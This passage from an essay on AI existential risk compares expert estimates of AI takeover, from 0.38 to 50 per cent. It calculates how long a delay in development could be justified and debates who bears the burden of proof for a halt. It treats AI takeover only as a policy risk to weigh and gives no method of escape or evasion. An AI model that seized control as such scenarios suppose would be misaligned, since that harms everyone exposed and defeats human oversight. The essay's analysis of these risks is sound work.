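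The philosopher Carissa Véliz is much more sceptical. In The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), she says the truth is probably closer to the findings of an older study of "superforecasters" (people with good records of prediction) and other experts, which put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by the end of the century at 0.38 per cent. But her main point is that the predictions differ so much because nobody knows, so we can learn little about the world from them. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who has given a figure of 10 to 20 per cent, agrees that anyone who offers such a number is "just making a wild guess" (quoted in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026)).

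Other surveys produce much higher figures because their questions cover much smaller disasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median superforecaster gave a 70 per cent chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050, which is not evidence that superforecasters expect a takeover.

### Short delays and indefinite halts

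A delay can at most eliminate the initial risk. Under this section's first assumptions, each year of delay does as much harm as 0.75 points of risk, so the maximum number of years that could be justified is the initial risk in points divided by 0.75.

| Initial risk of takeover | Longest delay that could break even |
|---|---|
| 0.38% | 6 months |
| 1% | 16 months |
| 5% | About 7 years |
| 10% | About 13 years |
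| 50% | Longer than most people now alive will live |

These limits are generous, because a real delay would remove only part of the risk, if any. Under them, someone with a low estimate of the risk can support a short delay but not an indefinite halt. At a risk of 1 per cent, a six-month delay loses about 0.38 points, so it is worthwhile if it removes two-fifths of the danger. That might be possible if the first months of safety research are the most productive. A 30-year halt would lose more than 20 points and could gain at most one.

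Carlsmith's estimate of more than 10 per cent could therefore justify several years of delay, even for someone who cares only about people alive now. Justifying a halt of many decades requires either a risk estimate like Irving's or some concern for future generations. If future people matter enough, even a 1 per cent risk could justify a very long delay, as Bostrom himself argued in 2003. This holds only if the delay lowers the risk and does not become a permanent ban.

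Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Slowing and stopping are very different requests, and someone who thinks the risk is 1 per cent could reasonably agree to slow development but not to stop it.

### Who has to prove what?

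Estimates of the risk range from 0.38 to 50 per cent, so whether development continues may depend on who has to prove their case. If developers must show that the risk is below 1 per cent before they continue, they will have to stop, because nobody can show this for a superintelligence. Development will continue if advocates of a halt must instead show that the risk is above 10 per cent, since they can't prove that either.

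Supporters of a halt think developers should have to show that their systems are safe, as aircraft makers and drug companies do. They argue that an AI catastrophe could be irreversible and that the people exposed to it haven't agreed to the risk. Véliz compares this to the 2008 financial crisis, when bankers gambled with other people's money, and says the people who bear most of the risk from AI aren't the ones making the decisions. Irving adds that waiting for proof amounts to a decision to continue, because he expects the main disagreements to last until it is too late to change course.

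Ordinary risk-management standards also give this side some support. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) notes that many such standards treat a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable", a level that would normally make precautions compulsory. But the expert panel it describes counted $100 billion of losses as a catastrophe, and compulsory precautions can be much less drastic than a halt.

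Opponents reply that whoever makes the more surprising claim should have to prove it. *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that reasonable people should allow at least a 1 per cent chance of superintelligence within five years, and that AI risk therefore calls for urgent investigation and precautions. A critic answered that superintelligence could arrive in any of many decades, so the chance that it will arrive in this one is very small unless there is strong evidence for it. This is a fair starting point, but the critic needs to explain why recent rapid progress isn't such evidence. The post doesn't specify which precautions to take, so it doesn't argue for a halt.

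Bostrom's argument makes it harder to place the whole burden of proof on either side. Requiring developers to prove safety makes most sense when doing nothing is safe, and he points out that everyone now alive will die without some great advance in medicine. Sick people whom AI might have saved would not have agreed to a halt either. Drug regulators face the same problem, since patients sometimes die while a good medicine is still in trials. They still insist on trials, but a drug trial ends after a few years and puts only a small number of volunteers at risk, while a superintelligence can't be tested on a few hundred people first.

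The burden of proof can also depend on the proposal. A six-month delay does fairly little harm, and governments can reverse it, so it needs less evidence than a halt that could last for decades. Building a superintelligence needs a great deal of evidence because it might be impossible to reverse. Developers who had to make a safety case would still need to know how much risk the regulator would accept. If the limit were 0.01 per cent and a system already had a risk of 1 per cent, the remaining safety work could save at most 0.99 per cent of the people now alive. If that work took longer than about 16 months, and AI would end nearly all deaths, the delay would lead to more deaths among those people than the work prevented. A regulator who also counted future generations could still reasonably insist on the strict limit.
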